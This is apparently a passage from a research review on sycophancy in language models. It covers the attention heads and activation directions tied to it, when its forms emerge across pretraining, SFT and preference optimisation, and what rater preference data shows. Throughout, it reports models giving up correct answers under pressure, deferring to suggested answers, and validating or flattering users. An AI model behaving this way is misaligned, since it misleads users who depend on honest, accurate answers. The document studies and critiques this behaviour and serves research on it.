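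### Heads that respond to falsehood

An activation direction describes a model's internal state at one point in a text, but does not identify the components that produced it, many of which are attention heads. At each position in the text, a head gives every earlier position a weight, collects information mainly from those with the highest weights, and adds the result to the activations. Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads and Llama-3.1-70B has 5,120.

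*From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024) identified the 64 attention heads with the largest effect on a model's reply to a challenge. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* reports that in Gemma-3, the heads most closely linked to giving in attend mainly to the later part of the conversation, where the user objects.

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, examined whether such heads also contribute to other tasks, using twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. In the sycophancy task, the user proposes a right or wrong answer to a trivia question and asks, "Am I correct?" In the second task, which Pandey calls factual lying, the model judges whether a statement is true or false. In the third, the prompt instructs the model to lie. Pandey ranked the heads by how much each one's contribution changed between two versions of a task, such as one where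 the user's answer is right and one where it is wrong.

In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the top 15 heads for sycophancy were also in the top 15 for true-or-false judgements, where about one would be expected by chance. Across the twelve models, the shared fraction ranged from 40% to 87%, with a median of 67%. In seven models, the overlap between sycophancy and instructed lying ranged from 25% to 74%.

The same heads could rank highly in two tasks but work together differently in each, so Pandey used path patching to trace the connections between them. This method starts with two runs of the model, here one in which the user's answer is right and one in which it is wrong. The researcher repeats the second run but replaces what one head passes to one later component with the value from the first run. If the log-odds of a "yes" were 4 in the first run and 1 in the second, and the replacement raises them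 to 1.6, that connection accounts for 20% of the difference. Repeating this for many connections maps their causal effects.

In Gemma-2-2B, the maps for sycophancy and true-or-false judgements correlated at 0.993 across 275 connections. In Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, the maps for all three tasks correlated at 0.988 or higher.

Pandey then set the output of the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B to zero. Agreement with wrong users rose from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on the true-or-false questions went from 69% to 70%. So in this model, the shared heads reduce agreement with wrong users. If they carried a disposition to please, removing them should have made the model less agreeable.

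The role of the shared heads varies between models. Qwen3-8B initially agreed with every user who was wrong, and silencing its shared heads lowered agreement by 61 percentage points. In Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the outputs of the 57 shared heads with their averages made no clear difference, perhaps because a model that large has other components that can perform the same function.

Gemma-2-2B's steady accuracy also complicates the claim of shared machinery. If the model needed these heads to tell true statements from false ones, silencing them should have reduced its accuracy. The heads' activity may reflect whether a statement is false in both tasks, but affect the model's answer only when a user is pressing for agreement.

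For a fourth task, Pandey used contested claims with no correct answer, such as "Pineapple belongs on pizza". Some of the same heads ranked highly again in the five models tested, but they added a different direction to the activations, so one head can serve both opinion and factual tasks. The opinion direction had an absolute cosine similarity below 0.14 with the direction for factual correctness. By comparison, the average cosine similarity between the leading heads' contributions for sycophancy and for true-or-false judgements ranged from 0.43 to 0.81 across models.

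The overlap in heads is also smaller than the reported ratio to chance suggests. Pandey reports that sycophancy, true-or-false judgements and opinions have at least 51 times as many heads in common as expected by chance. Chance would produce so few matches across three short lists that four common heads in Gemma-2-2B are enough to reach that ratio. Silencing the common heads lowered agreement with opinions by 6.5 points in Llama-3.3-70B and raised it slightly in Gemma-2-2B.

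### What survives training against sycophancy

Pandey found that sycophancy and true-or-false judgements shared most of their top heads even in a model that was much less sycophantic. Llama-3.3-70B has the same pretrained base as Llama-3.1-70B but newer post-training, and it agreed with wrong users 3.5% of the time, compared with 39% for the older model. Sycophancy and true-or-false judgements shared 51 of the top 72 heads in the newer model and 57 in the older one.

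Pandey also trained two smaller models against sycophancy with DPO, using 1,000 pairs in which the preferred reply corrected a user who was wrong or agreed with one who was right. Agreement with wrong users fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. To test whether the models' internals had changed, Pandey trained a probe on the sycophancy task and used it to detect false statements. The probe's AUROC fell from 0.844 to 0.836 in Mistral and from 0.674 to 0.648 in Gemma. Control training with shuffled preferences changed the AUROC by no more than 0.002.

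Pandey concludes that training masks the circuit without removing it. The circuit's survival would suggest a hidden sycophantic disposition only if the surviving part favours agreement with the user. If the circuit instead detects false claims, successful training should leave it intact, because a model has to detect its users' errors to correct them.

Pandey's sycophancy task compares users who are wrong with users who are right, so every prompt contains an opinion and only its truth varies. The true-or-false task also varies truth, so heads that respond to falsehood will rank highly in both, whether or not they have anything to do with pleasing people. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, arguing that the heads probably reflect truthfulness rather than opinion.

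Two sets of probes gave conflicting results. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained probes on four kinds of truth and found that they worked on one another's examples but not on sycophantic lying. Pandey's probes transferred from sycophancy to false statements with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models, but only 0.61 in a fourth. Pandey attributes the earlier failure to probes that had learned details specific to each task. However, Pandey labelled the sycophancy examples by whether the user was wrong, not by whether the model agreed. The successful probes could therefore do well on both tasks by recognising false claims, which may explain the conflict.

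### Where the user's opinion enters

Chen and colleagues looked for heads that carry the opinion by comparing the same science question with and without a wrong opinion, such as "I believe the answer is (B)". They used only questions that the model answered correctly without the opinion and incorrectly with it. The opinion also changes the letter the model produces, so they added a second comparison, with no opinion, in which two answers swapped letters. Heads that matter only in the first comparison are likely to carry the opinion, since heads that matter in both help to produce any answer.

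In Llama-3.1-8B, the opinion began to affect the last position in the prompt around layer 12, but the answer was settled only from layer 17. Most of the sycophantic answers depended on a few early heads. Replacing the output of four of these heads with their output from the run without an opinion cut the rate of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%. Doing the same with ten heads reduced the rate to 18.6% in Mistral-7B and 23.0% in Gemma-2-9B.

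These heads are more likely than Pandey's to cause sycophancy, because removing their contribution makes the model less sycophantic. They also matter across several kinds of prompt. Chen and colleagues tested questions without answer letters, opinions that described an answer without naming it ("the lightest and most abundant element" for hydrogen), and conversations in which the user proposed the wrong answer only after the model had given the right one. In Llama, eight of the ten most important early heads were the same each time.

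The overlap largely disappeared when the user objected without proposing an answer (a bare challenge). With "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", only four of the ten heads matched, and the correlation between the heads' effects was 0.27, compared with at least 0.73 for the other prompts. Several of the heads specific to bare challenges encoded the model's original answer and seemed to suppress it. Mistral showed the same pattern, but Gemma abandoned its answer after bare challenges too rarely to test for it.

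In-prompt deference and capitulation to a named alternative seem to use mostly the same early attention heads, even though they happen at different points in a conversation. Capitulation to a bare challenge uses largely different heads from capitulation to a named alternative, although most researchers would count the two as one form. This split fits Huang and Zhang's finding that models' rankings when a user stated an opinion were unrelated to their rankings when a user objected.

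It is less clear whether the opinion heads have anything to do with people. Chen and colleagues also examined the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. A base model has no settled notion of a user, so they inserted the sentence "The answer is (B)" into the text without a speaker. Seven of the ten strongest early heads were the same in the base and chat models, although their effects were more than twice as large in the chat model. These heads may therefore carry any suggested answer, whether or not there is a user to please. Comparing their response to a user's opinion with their response to the same opinion from a stranger would help to show whether the user matters.

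### Warmth, approval and conflict avoidance

Jain and colleagues divide sycophancy by its supposed motive instead of its subject. They had Gemma-2 play warm, approval-seeking and conflict-avoiding characters, and a probe could tell the three apart perfectly, but the model was not acting as an assistant. In one situation, it speaks for Sarah, a patient with private doubts about her treatment. When her respected doctor praises her, all three characters accept the praise and keep quiet about the doubts.

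A direction shared by the three characters accounted for about 40% of the variation in how they moved the activations away from those of a neutral character. The characters differed in smaller components, and their average shifts had cosines between 0.63 and 0.87.

Some of this similarity arises because the researchers subtracted the same neutral average from each character's average. If the four averages were equally long and perpendicular to one another, the three differences would still have pairwise cosines of 0.5. The observed cosines are higher than 0.5, but comparing them with zero would overstate the similarity. All three character descriptions also involve adjusting a position for social reasons, and this overlap alone could produce a common direction.

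Jain and colleagues write in their abstract that the modes "rely on distinct attention circuitry", but in their detailed findings they describe a "largely shared set of attention heads rather than distinct circuits". Their results support the second description. Of the 96 heads they tested, 26 mattered at least 1.5 times as much for the warm character as for the other two, and none was selective for approval-seeking or conflict avoidance. Removing the ten most important heads together produced less than 5% of the effect of removing a whole layer.

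It remains uncertain whether the three modes exist in the model when it isn't asked to adopt them. A probe scored 96.7% in the test without character descriptions, for which the researchers wrote 20 scenarios for each mode and 20 neutral ones. The warm scenarios involved a vulnerable person seeking reassurance, the approval-seeking ones a chance of recognition or promotion, and the conflict-avoiding ones a hostile person. The researchers recorded the activations before the model replied, so the probe's score would have been the same even if the model had then disagreed with the person in every scenario.

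In a stricter test, a probe trained on the characters did little better than chance (33.3%) when applied directly to the scenarios. Its accuracy rose to 58.3% at layer 18 and 81.7% at layer 22 after the researchers standardised each set of activations separately, which removes the constant shift caused by the character descriptions. The directions barely aligned, with cosines of 0.08 to 0.12.

Playing a warm character therefore overlaps somewhat with meeting a vulnerable person. The overlap may come from the subject matter, because the warm character's description mentions people who "seem upset" and the approval-seeking character's mentions recognition and opportunity. For now, the three modes are best seen as the researchers' categories. The case for treating them as natural categories would be stronger if, within each kind of scenario, the difference between giving way and holding firm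 had its own direction.

In an earlier paper, *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025), the same team, Jain, Yost and Abdullah, proposed that a sycophancy direction might be a sum of trait directions, for example agreeableness minus conscientiousness. They calculated directions for the six traits of HEXACO, a model of human personality, in four small models. Sycophancy aligned most closely with extraversion and hardly at all with conscientiousness, which does not support their example. It also aligned with honesty-humility, although people who score high on that trait are supposed to flatter less. These results are only cosine similarities, and the researchers had not yet tested whether adding or removing trait directions changes sycophancy. Even a good fit would not show how many dispositions there are, because one direction can be the sum of several others and still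 act as a unit.

*Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (Wang, Zou and Wu, 2026) gives better evidence that factual and social sycophancy share a component. Three Qwen3.5 models each wrote a sycophantic and an independent answer to 1,400 requests in seven areas, including false premises, bad plans, questionable conduct and emotional validation. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then looked for the feature whose activity differed most, on average, between the two answers.

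In 47.7% of the pairs, this feature was among the 50 with the largest increases in the smallest model. The figure for the largest model was 78.0%, and it was the highest of the three models in every area. Adding the feature's direction to the smallest model turned 87.7% of its independent answers sycophantic. However, the models wrote the sycophantic answers under instruction, so the feature may partly represent the style a model adopts when told to be sycophantic. Wang and colleagues also chose the feature for its average across all seven areas, which favours a common feature over one that is strong in a single area.

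### How partial sharing can look like unity or separation

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different things. Suppose a single attention head adds (2, 2, 0) to the activations when a model gives in to the user on a fact and (2, 0, 2) when it gives in on an opinion. The first number represents giving in, the second represents facts, and the third represents opinions. Comparing which heads are involved will show complete overlap, comparing directions will give a cosine of 0.5, and a probe trained to tell the two cases apart will separate them perfectly. Steering along (1, 0, 0) will increase both kinds of agreement.

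In Gemma-3-12B, the directions for giving way on facts and on opinions had a cosine similarity of 0.84, yet a probe that Baez and colleagues trained to tell the two kinds of concession apart did so perfectly. A similar probe scored 0.99 on replies in which the model had held firm, so the probes probably relied in large part on differences between factual and opinion conversations. In Pandey's models, by contrast, the directions differed, although the attention heads coincided.

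Perfect separation between the types of agreement is weak evidence against a common disposition, since prompts about different subjects will nearly always produce different internal activity. Shared components are also weak evidence for one unless they overlap more than those of unrelated tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B, Pandey found that 41 of the 100 features most involved in sycophancy were also among the top 100 for true-or-false judgements, but 24 were also among the top 100 for deciding whether a film review was positive.

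If removing one component reduced several forms of sycophancy at once, that would be much stronger evidence of shared machinery. The opinion heads are the closest candidate so far, but they are only known to carry an answer that someone has proposed. The model's response to a bare challenge depends largely on other heads, and a user who shares a poem and hopes for praise may not have proposed an answer.

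## Do the forms appear at the same stage of training?

The early attention heads that carry a suggested answer are mostly the same in the base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, so part of the model's deference to answers suggested in the prompt may come from pretraining. If other forms of sycophancy appear only after pretraining, then pretraining alone can't have produced all of them.

In late 2026, two teams traced the forms through training by testing the versions of open models that developers release after each stage. Yao and colleagues concluded that deference comes from pretraining and capitulation from later training. Yang and colleagues found that base models give up correct answers more often than finished models do. These results conflict less than they seem to, mainly because the teams put different kinds of pressure on the models.

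### Gap, push and flip

Yao and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and read the probability of each letter just before the model answered. They asked each question plainly, then again with an added sentence that named an option, such as "I think the answer is B". From these probabilities they calculated the gap, or how far the model's own answer leads the suggested one:

gap = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

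The gap on the plain question is the model's firmness. The push is how much of that gap the added sentence removes:

push = gap without the suggestion − gap with the suggestion

A flip happens when the suggested answer becomes the model's answer, which requires a push at least as large as the original gap.

Suppose a base model and the chatbot trained from it both answer the same five questions correctly. The base model's gaps are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 3 and 4, and the chatbot's are 1.5, 4, 6, 9 and 12. If a user's suggestion pushes both models by 2 on every question, the base model flips on three questions and the chatbot on one. The flip rates of 60% and 20% make the chatbot look much more resistant, although the suggestion moved both models equally far.

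Real models differ in this way. Post-training (all training after pretraining) multiplied the typical gap between a model's first and second choices by 2 to 20, depending on the model and the questions, but raised accuracy on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, by at most three points. Size made much less difference, since the base Llama-3.1 with 70 billion parameters was less firm than the chat version with 8 billion. Chat models therefore changed their answers less often than their base models when a question came with a suggestion, even though the suggestion pushed them at least as strongly. Their larger gaps also make their wrong answers harder to correct.

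### Deference in base models

Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages (OLMo-2, Llama-3.1, Tülu-3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral) on four sets of questions. Every base model moved towards claims in the prompt, and it moved further when the claims came from some speakers than from others. A professor of the subject, for example, had more effect than a stranger "who gets these things wrong almost every time". The researchers chose ten such comparisons and checked whether each came out the same way in the base model and the released one. It did in 196 of 200 cases across the lineages and question sets.

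However, much of the push comes from merely mentioning an answer, not from deference to anyone. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" doesn't claim that B is correct, but it produced between half and all of the push that a professor's statement did. In the base models, the unreliable stranger had about the same effect as this mention. The professor and the user each added roughly one unit of log-odds, which multiplies the odds of the suggested answer by about 2.7.

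Post-training raised that extra push to between two and four units in OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, and left it roughly unchanged in the two lineages built on Llama-3.1. In-prompt deference therefore begins in pretraining, but in three of the five lineages at least half of its final strength comes from later stages.

### Capitulation after a bare objection

The same researchers also let the model answer first and then replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." They sorted each model's correct answers into fifths by firmness to compare models on answers that were about equally firm. Base models abandoned at most 20% of their answers in nearly every fifth. Most released models abandoned more than half of their least firm answers. Released models abandoned between 6% and 52% of their firmest answers. Every post-trained checkpoint abandoned equally firm answers more often than its base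 model did.

Although there are 13 checkpoints, the evidence about base models comes from only three, because Tülu-3 and Llama-3.1 share a base model and OLMo-2's base stopped answering with letters in the second turn. One of the three, Qwen2.5, went above 20% in its two least firm fifths. Base models also gave way more on a set of questions with only two options, where an objection to one option points to the other and so is hardly a bare objection.

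Naming an alternative had a much stronger effect. When the user replied "I think the answer is X", post-trained models switched to X on 61% to 100% of questions, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence came before their answer. In most of these models, a firmer answer did little to prevent switching. But the base version of Llama-3.1 also switched on about half of the questions, however firm its answer. Post-training is therefore a good explanation for capitulation to bare objections, but a weaker one for capitulation to a named alternative.

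### Three benchmarks through three pipelines

Yang and colleagues tracked more forms of sycophancy in SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B. They used *SycEval* to measure how often a model replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. They measured opinion conformity with a test by Perez and colleagues in which users describe themselves and their beliefs, then ask the model to choose between two positions. A score of 50% is neutral. Their social score averages four rates from *ELEPHANT*, covering validation, indirectness and framing.

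| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SycEval* | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 42.6% |
| *SycEval* | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 67.9% |
| *SycEval* | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.7% |
| Opinion conformity | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinion conformity | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 93.5% |
| Opinion conformity | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 93.5% |
| Social sycophancy | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.5% |
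| Social sycophancy | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 86.8% |
| Social sycophancy | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 74.0% |

In all three pipelines, the *SycEval* score falls from base to final model while the other two scores rise. A single disposition that set the level of every form would not produce this pattern on its own.

Much of the fall in *SycEval* comes from mathematics. Between the base and final versions of SmolLM3, the rate dropped from 65.6% to 25.2% on maths questions but rose from 66.1% to 80.2% on medical ones. Tülu 3's rates moved in the same directions, and OLMo 3's medical rate barely changed.

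The mix of questions changed too, because the score counts only exchanges that start from a correct answer. The published rates imply that maths made up about a third of these exchanges for Tülu 3's base model and more than half for the final one. With the base model's mix, the final score would have been about 56%, only slightly below the base model's 59%. The fall may largely reflect that the models got better at maths and held to their maths answers more firmly.

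The base models' opinion scores may overstate their sycophancy. In one item, a researcher called Mark introduces himself, says he disagrees with a view about his field, and asks whether the model agrees with it. The text ends with "Answer:", so a base model may be predicting what Mark would answer. According to Yao and colleagues, a blogger who reran one of these opinion tests on OpenAI's base models in 2023 found little or no sycophancy.

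The social score combines forms that develop at different stages of training. On general advice, the base models already accepted the user's framing in 91% to 94% of their coherent responses, and the final models did so in 82% to 96%. Validation of the user rose from 37–47% in the base models to 65–84% after SFT. It rose more on posts by writers at fault, from 14–20% to 59–74%. Indirectness also rose sharply at SFT.

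High framing scores in base models may not come from a wish to please. A model accepts a question's premise whenever it answers without challenging that premise, and people giving general advice did so 63% of the time. Base models are also hard to score because only 15% to 48% of their responses were coherent and relevant. When asked for a one-word verdict on both sides of a conflict, SmolLM3's base model cleared both parties in 0.1% of cases and OLMo 3's in 98.6%, because each model almost always gave the same verdict regardless of the post's content.

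SmolLM3 has an extra stage of reasoning training between pretraining and SFT. That stage raised opinion conformity to 96.1% and cut the *SycEval* score to 24.5%. SFT then more than doubled the *SycEval* score and slightly lowered opinion conformity. The comparison of base and final scores does not show either reversal.

### Why base models look both stubborn and pliable

The two teams tested the same base model, Llama-3.1-8B, but got very different rates of capitulation. In most fifths, it abandoned no more than 20% of its answers after the bare objection that Yao and colleagues used. In *SycEval*, it abandoned 59% of its correct answers.

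The difference in pressure could explain most of this. Every objection Yang and colleagues used named a wrong answer, and half added an invented argument or study. Just naming an alternative already made this base model switch about half the time, so 59% under stronger pressure is not surprising. Half of the objections also came before the model had answered, which makes them tests of in-prompt deference. *SycEval* therefore combines a form that base models clearly have with one they mostly lack.

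The format adds to the effect. For base models, the transcript of a later objection ended with "Revised Answer:". Because these models continue text, this wording strongly cues them to produce a different answer. Yao and colleagues asked for a single letter, with no such cue.

Low firmness also makes base models look pliable. Post-training can lower the *SycEval* score simply by widening the gaps. Yang and colleagues counted changed answers but did not measure the push, so we can't tell from their results how much of the fall came from firmness. Huang and Cai's design has a different complication, because some of the verdicts they planted may be ones the model would never have given and so drops easily.

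Some conflicts remain. Yao and colleagues report that *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* found that base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters abandoned about half of their answers after a bare challenge. Those models were smaller and may have been less firm in their answers, but nobody has compared them with the larger ones at equal firmness.

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, report a conflicting result in the other direction. They inserted misleading cues, such as a casual hint, a wrongly labelled example or a fake earlier answer from the assistant, and found that base models generally caved much less than chat models. Yao and colleagues consider this compatible with their own results, but firmness can't explain it, because base models are less firm and should cave more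 to an equally strong hint. The mix of cues might explain it, since a fake earlier answer puts the model in a conversation, where chat models are more likely to cave.

Gupta and colleagues also found that biases with similar effects on behaviour had different activation directions, and that how much these directions overlapped varied by model. If post-training produced these weaknesses, it may have produced several separate ones rather than a single general one.

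### What preference optimisation changes

Yang and colleagues reject the common view that preference learning is the main cause of sycophancy, because preference optimisation raised the sycophancy score in only four of their nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. After SFT, each model's score was already at least 92% of its score after preference optimisation.

Some forms change much more than the average across forms. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, tested two of the same pipelines with 1,000 MMLU questions that every model in their study answered correctly. The user then objected in one of 11 ways without naming another answer. The first row of the table gives their results, and the other rows come from Yang and colleagues. All figures are percentage-point changes from the end of SFT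 to the end of preference optimisation.

| Form | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capitulation to bare objections | +19.1 | −4.4 |
| Giving up correct answers in *SycEval* | +3.3 | −5.8 |
| Opinion conformity | +2.2 | +7.2 |
| Validation of writers at fault | +13.6 | −4.5 |
| Indirectness with writers at fault | +18.1 | +15.7 |
| Accepting the framing of writers at fault | −17.2 | −1.5 |

In OLMo 3, preference optimisation made the model much more likely to validate a writer at fault and much less likely to accept the writer's account. Because both rates come from the same posts and the same judge, they are better evidence that the forms are separate than comparisons between benchmarks. But part of the change may be in manner. A reply that sympathises, hedges and then questions the writer's story would score high on validation and indirectness and low on framing, and it might be a good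 reply.

The effect of the stage also depends on the data. Half of OLMo 3's preference pairs matched a preferred reply from a large model, Qwen3-32B, with a rejected reply from a small one, Qwen3-0.6B. The large model capitulated to 13.6% of bare objections and the small one to 0.6%. Blank and colleagues trained 15 new versions of OLMo 3 with different pairs of teacher models. The ratio between the two teachers' capitulation rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the new versions' rates. When the researchers swapped the original teachers, so that training favoured the small model's replies, OLMo 3's rate fell from 12.5% to 0.6%. The swap also cut its accuracy on MMLU from 56.3% to 39.3%.

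The training pairs showed little sign of rewarding agreement. A language-model judge classified about 6% of both the preferred and the rejected replies as agreeing with the user. When only one reply in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that reply was preferred 10.6% of the time. Preference optimisation can therefore increase capitulation even when the preference data do not reward agreement, so raters' preferences are only one possible cause.

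Blank and colleagues also tried objections that named a wrong answer. OLMo 3 gave in to 97.5% of these after SFT, so preference optimisation had almost no room to increase the rate. When the researchers trained Tülu 3 on new preference pairs from the two Qwen models, its capitulation to bare objections rose from 11.4% to 27.0%, while its capitulation to named answers fell from 71.4% to 59.7%. These opposite changes within one training run fit the finding by Chen and colleagues that the two kinds of capitulation rely largely on different attention heads.

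Yang and colleagues also calculated a sycophancy direction from the opinion test and scored samples of each stage's training data along it. SFT replies and preferred replies had broadly similar average scores, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference pairs. For each model, the four highest-scoring datasets were all from SFT.

However, a high score is not a reliable sign of sycophancy. OLMo 3's highest-scoring dataset consists of maths problems about invented people, such as a farmer who weighs his cattle to check a news report. The average score is also less relevant to preference optimisation, which trains models on the difference between two replies. Preferred replies did score higher than rejected ones in all three models, though.

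### A sycophancy direction early in pretraining

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, searched OLMo 3's internal state for the origin of sycophancy. They had 17 pretraining checkpoints each continue descriptions of a character called Alex. Some descriptions made Alex sycophantic and others the opposite. The difference in activations between the two sets gave a direction, which they tested by steering.

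The researchers found usable directions after about 0.22% of pretraining. Directions from early checkpoints made the finished chatbot more sycophantic, even though the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final form. The researchers found a similar pattern in another model, Apertus-8B, whose first available checkpoint comes 1.4% of the way through pretraining.

These results concern what a model can represent and give little evidence about how it behaves by default. The same method also found an "evil" direction very early in training, because a model that predicts text has to be able to write villains. Likewise, a base model can learn to write flattering characters long before it flatters users itself. Later training might draw on that ability, which would explain why the early directions still work in the chatbot.

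The direction also provides little evidence about whether the forms share an origin, because the descriptions defined sycophancy as agreeing with people regardless of whether they were right, and the text the models wrote rarely included emotional validation. In OLMo 3, preference optimisation weakened the effect of steering with these directions but more than doubled capitulation to bare objections, so the strength of the direction is a poor guide to at least one form.

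### From timing to causes

The differences in timing count against a simple account in which one stage of training creates a disposition and every form follows from it. In-prompt deference and acceptance of the user's framing are present before SFT, while validation and capitulation to bare objections are much weaker or largely absent at that point. Later training must add something that validation and capitulation need.

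When a form of sycophancy first appears at a later stage of training, that stage may have added a new cause or only given an existing one an opportunity to show. For example, pretraining might give a model a general tendency to go along with whoever wrote the text so far. The model could show this tendency at once by accepting a premise, which takes no special skill, but it couldn't comfort a user by validating them until supervised fine-tuning (SFT) had taught it to reply as an assistant. Validation would then appear at SFT even though its cause was older.

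Two forms that appear at the same stage may still have separate causes. Validation and indirectness both rise sharply at SFT, but OLMo 3's SFT data contains more than two million examples from many sources. The model's comforting replies could come from one source and its hedged advice from another. Comparing checkpoints can't test this, but researchers could remove one source and repeat the training.

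A form may originate in a different stage of training from the one where it appears. Leading chatbots that had already gone through preference optimisation wrote a sizeable part of the SFT data for the models that Yang and colleagues studied. If preference optimisation made those chatbots validate users, a new model would pick up the habit at SFT by copying their replies.

Blank and colleagues provide some evidence that copying can have this effect. When they trained OLMo 3 with SFT on only the preferred replies from its preference data, capitulation to bare objections rose from 12.5% to 21.3%. This rise was a little under half of the one produced by preference optimisation. In a preliminary check, Yang and colleagues found that a collection of human preferences scored lower along their sycophancy direction than both the SFT and the preference data, but this check relies on the same doubtful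 measure. A more direct test would train two copies of one base model with SFT on the same prompts, one with replies written by people and the other with replies from a preference-trained chatbot, then compare how much each form of sycophancy increases.

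## Does rewarding approval or warmth raise all the forms together?

Most people like agreement, praise and comfort. If the people who compare a model's replies share these tastes, preference optimisation will reward all three, and one bias in training could produce every form of sycophancy.

The early basis for this argument is Sharma and colleagues' analysis of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature changed the chance that a rater preferred a reply, with the other features held equal. The model predicted new choices with 71.3% accuracy, about as well as a preference model with 52 billion parameters. No feature changed the chance by more than about six percentage points, but matching the user's beliefs was consistently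 among the most influential. Truthfulness also made raters more likely to prefer a reply.

This finding covers only one of the rater preferences the argument relies on. A rater who favours replies that share the user's politics might not favour replies that call a weak poem brilliant or abandon a correct answer. The argument needs evidence that raters prefer each form of sycophancy and that training on their preferences makes each form more common.

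### When a reward makes a behaviour more common

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when preference optimisation increases a behaviour. They start with a model that can give many different replies to a prompt. Training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's reward and β is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. When β is small, this gives:

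change in rate ≈ β × p(1 − p) × reward gap

Here p is the share of replies that already show the behaviour, and the reward gap is the average reward of replies with the behaviour minus that of replies without it.

The formula holds for any behaviour, so it applies to each form of sycophancy separately. Suppose raters like compliments and false agreement equally, so that each adds 1 to a reply's reward, and β is 1. Before training, the model compliments 50% of users who share a poem but agrees with only 2% of false claims. The exact calculation gives 73% for compliments and about 5% for false agreement after training. Anyone who saw only these results might wrongly conclude that raters like compliments much more than false agreement.

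A reward can also increase a form that raters don't care about. Suppose a model compliments the user in half of its replies to a false claim. It agrees with the claim in 40% of the replies with a compliment and in 10% of the others, or 25% overall. If compliments add 1 to the reward and agreement adds nothing, training raises compliments to 73% again. Agreement rises to 32%, but only because it already tended to accompany compliments.

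The preference model learns its reward from raters' choices, including choices between a reply that agrees with the user and one that corrects the user. In the standard model of preferences, the agreeing reply gets the higher reward on average if the log-odds that raters choose it have a positive average across such pairs. That average can be negative even when raters choose agreement more often than not. Suppose raters choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the agreement is absurd. They choose it 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds are slightly negative, so the correcting reply gets the higher reward on average.

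This analysis treats each prompt separately, but a model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a reward for praising poems could change its answers about geography. The formula doesn't predict how far such effects spread, which is where a common disposition would matter most.

### Which forms raters prefer

Cheng and colleagues compared preferred and rejected replies to 1,445 requests for advice from three preference datasets. They did the same for 10,000 random pairs of replies from HH-RLHF. The table shows how often the replies displayed each form of social sycophancy.

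| Form | Advice, preferred | Advice, rejected | HH-RLHF, preferred | HH-RLHF, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 38% | 33% | 5% | 4% |
| Indirectness | 58% | 54% | 47% | 41% |
| Accepting the user's framing | 18% | 19% | 55% | 55% |

Preferred replies were significantly more validating and more indirect, but no more likely to accept the user's framing. These differences are small, though strong training can amplify a small bias. The framing result is harder to reconcile with the argument, because the eleven models that Cheng and colleagues tested on general advice accepted the user's framing 28 points more often than people did, yet raters showed no preference for it in this data. Base models already accept most framings, so this form of sycophancy probably has another origin.

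*From Preference Data to Personalization* examines whether raters favour agreement even when it is undeserved. The researchers graded how far each reply endorsed the user's claims in HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena (where members of the public vote on models' replies) and Community Alignment (which sampled raters in five countries to capture diverse values). They calculated an agreeability gap, or how often the preferred reply was the more agreeable one minus how often it was the less agreeable.

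| Claims in the user's message | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Contested moral claims | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid moral claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |
| Unverifiable claims about the user's actions or work | +8.6% | +7.9% | −1.5% |

In HH-RLHF, the preference for more agreeable replies was much stronger for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones, so much of the apparent preference for agreement is a preference for correct answers. In Chatbot Arena, the preference was strongest for invalid moral claims, where agreement is sycophantic. Community Alignment's raters slightly preferred the less agreeable reply to such claims, and this preference was stronger when users made unsupported claims about themselves (−7.7%).

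The paper reports any category with more than 100 comparisons, so some of these figures may be imprecise. In a category with only slightly more than 100, chance alone could shift the gap by ten points or more, so Community Alignment's −2.3% may not differ from zero. The gaps also don't control for quality. Chatbot Arena usually compares replies from two different models, and the more agreeable model may also write better. Sharma and colleagues' analysis handles this better because it adjusts for other features of the replies.

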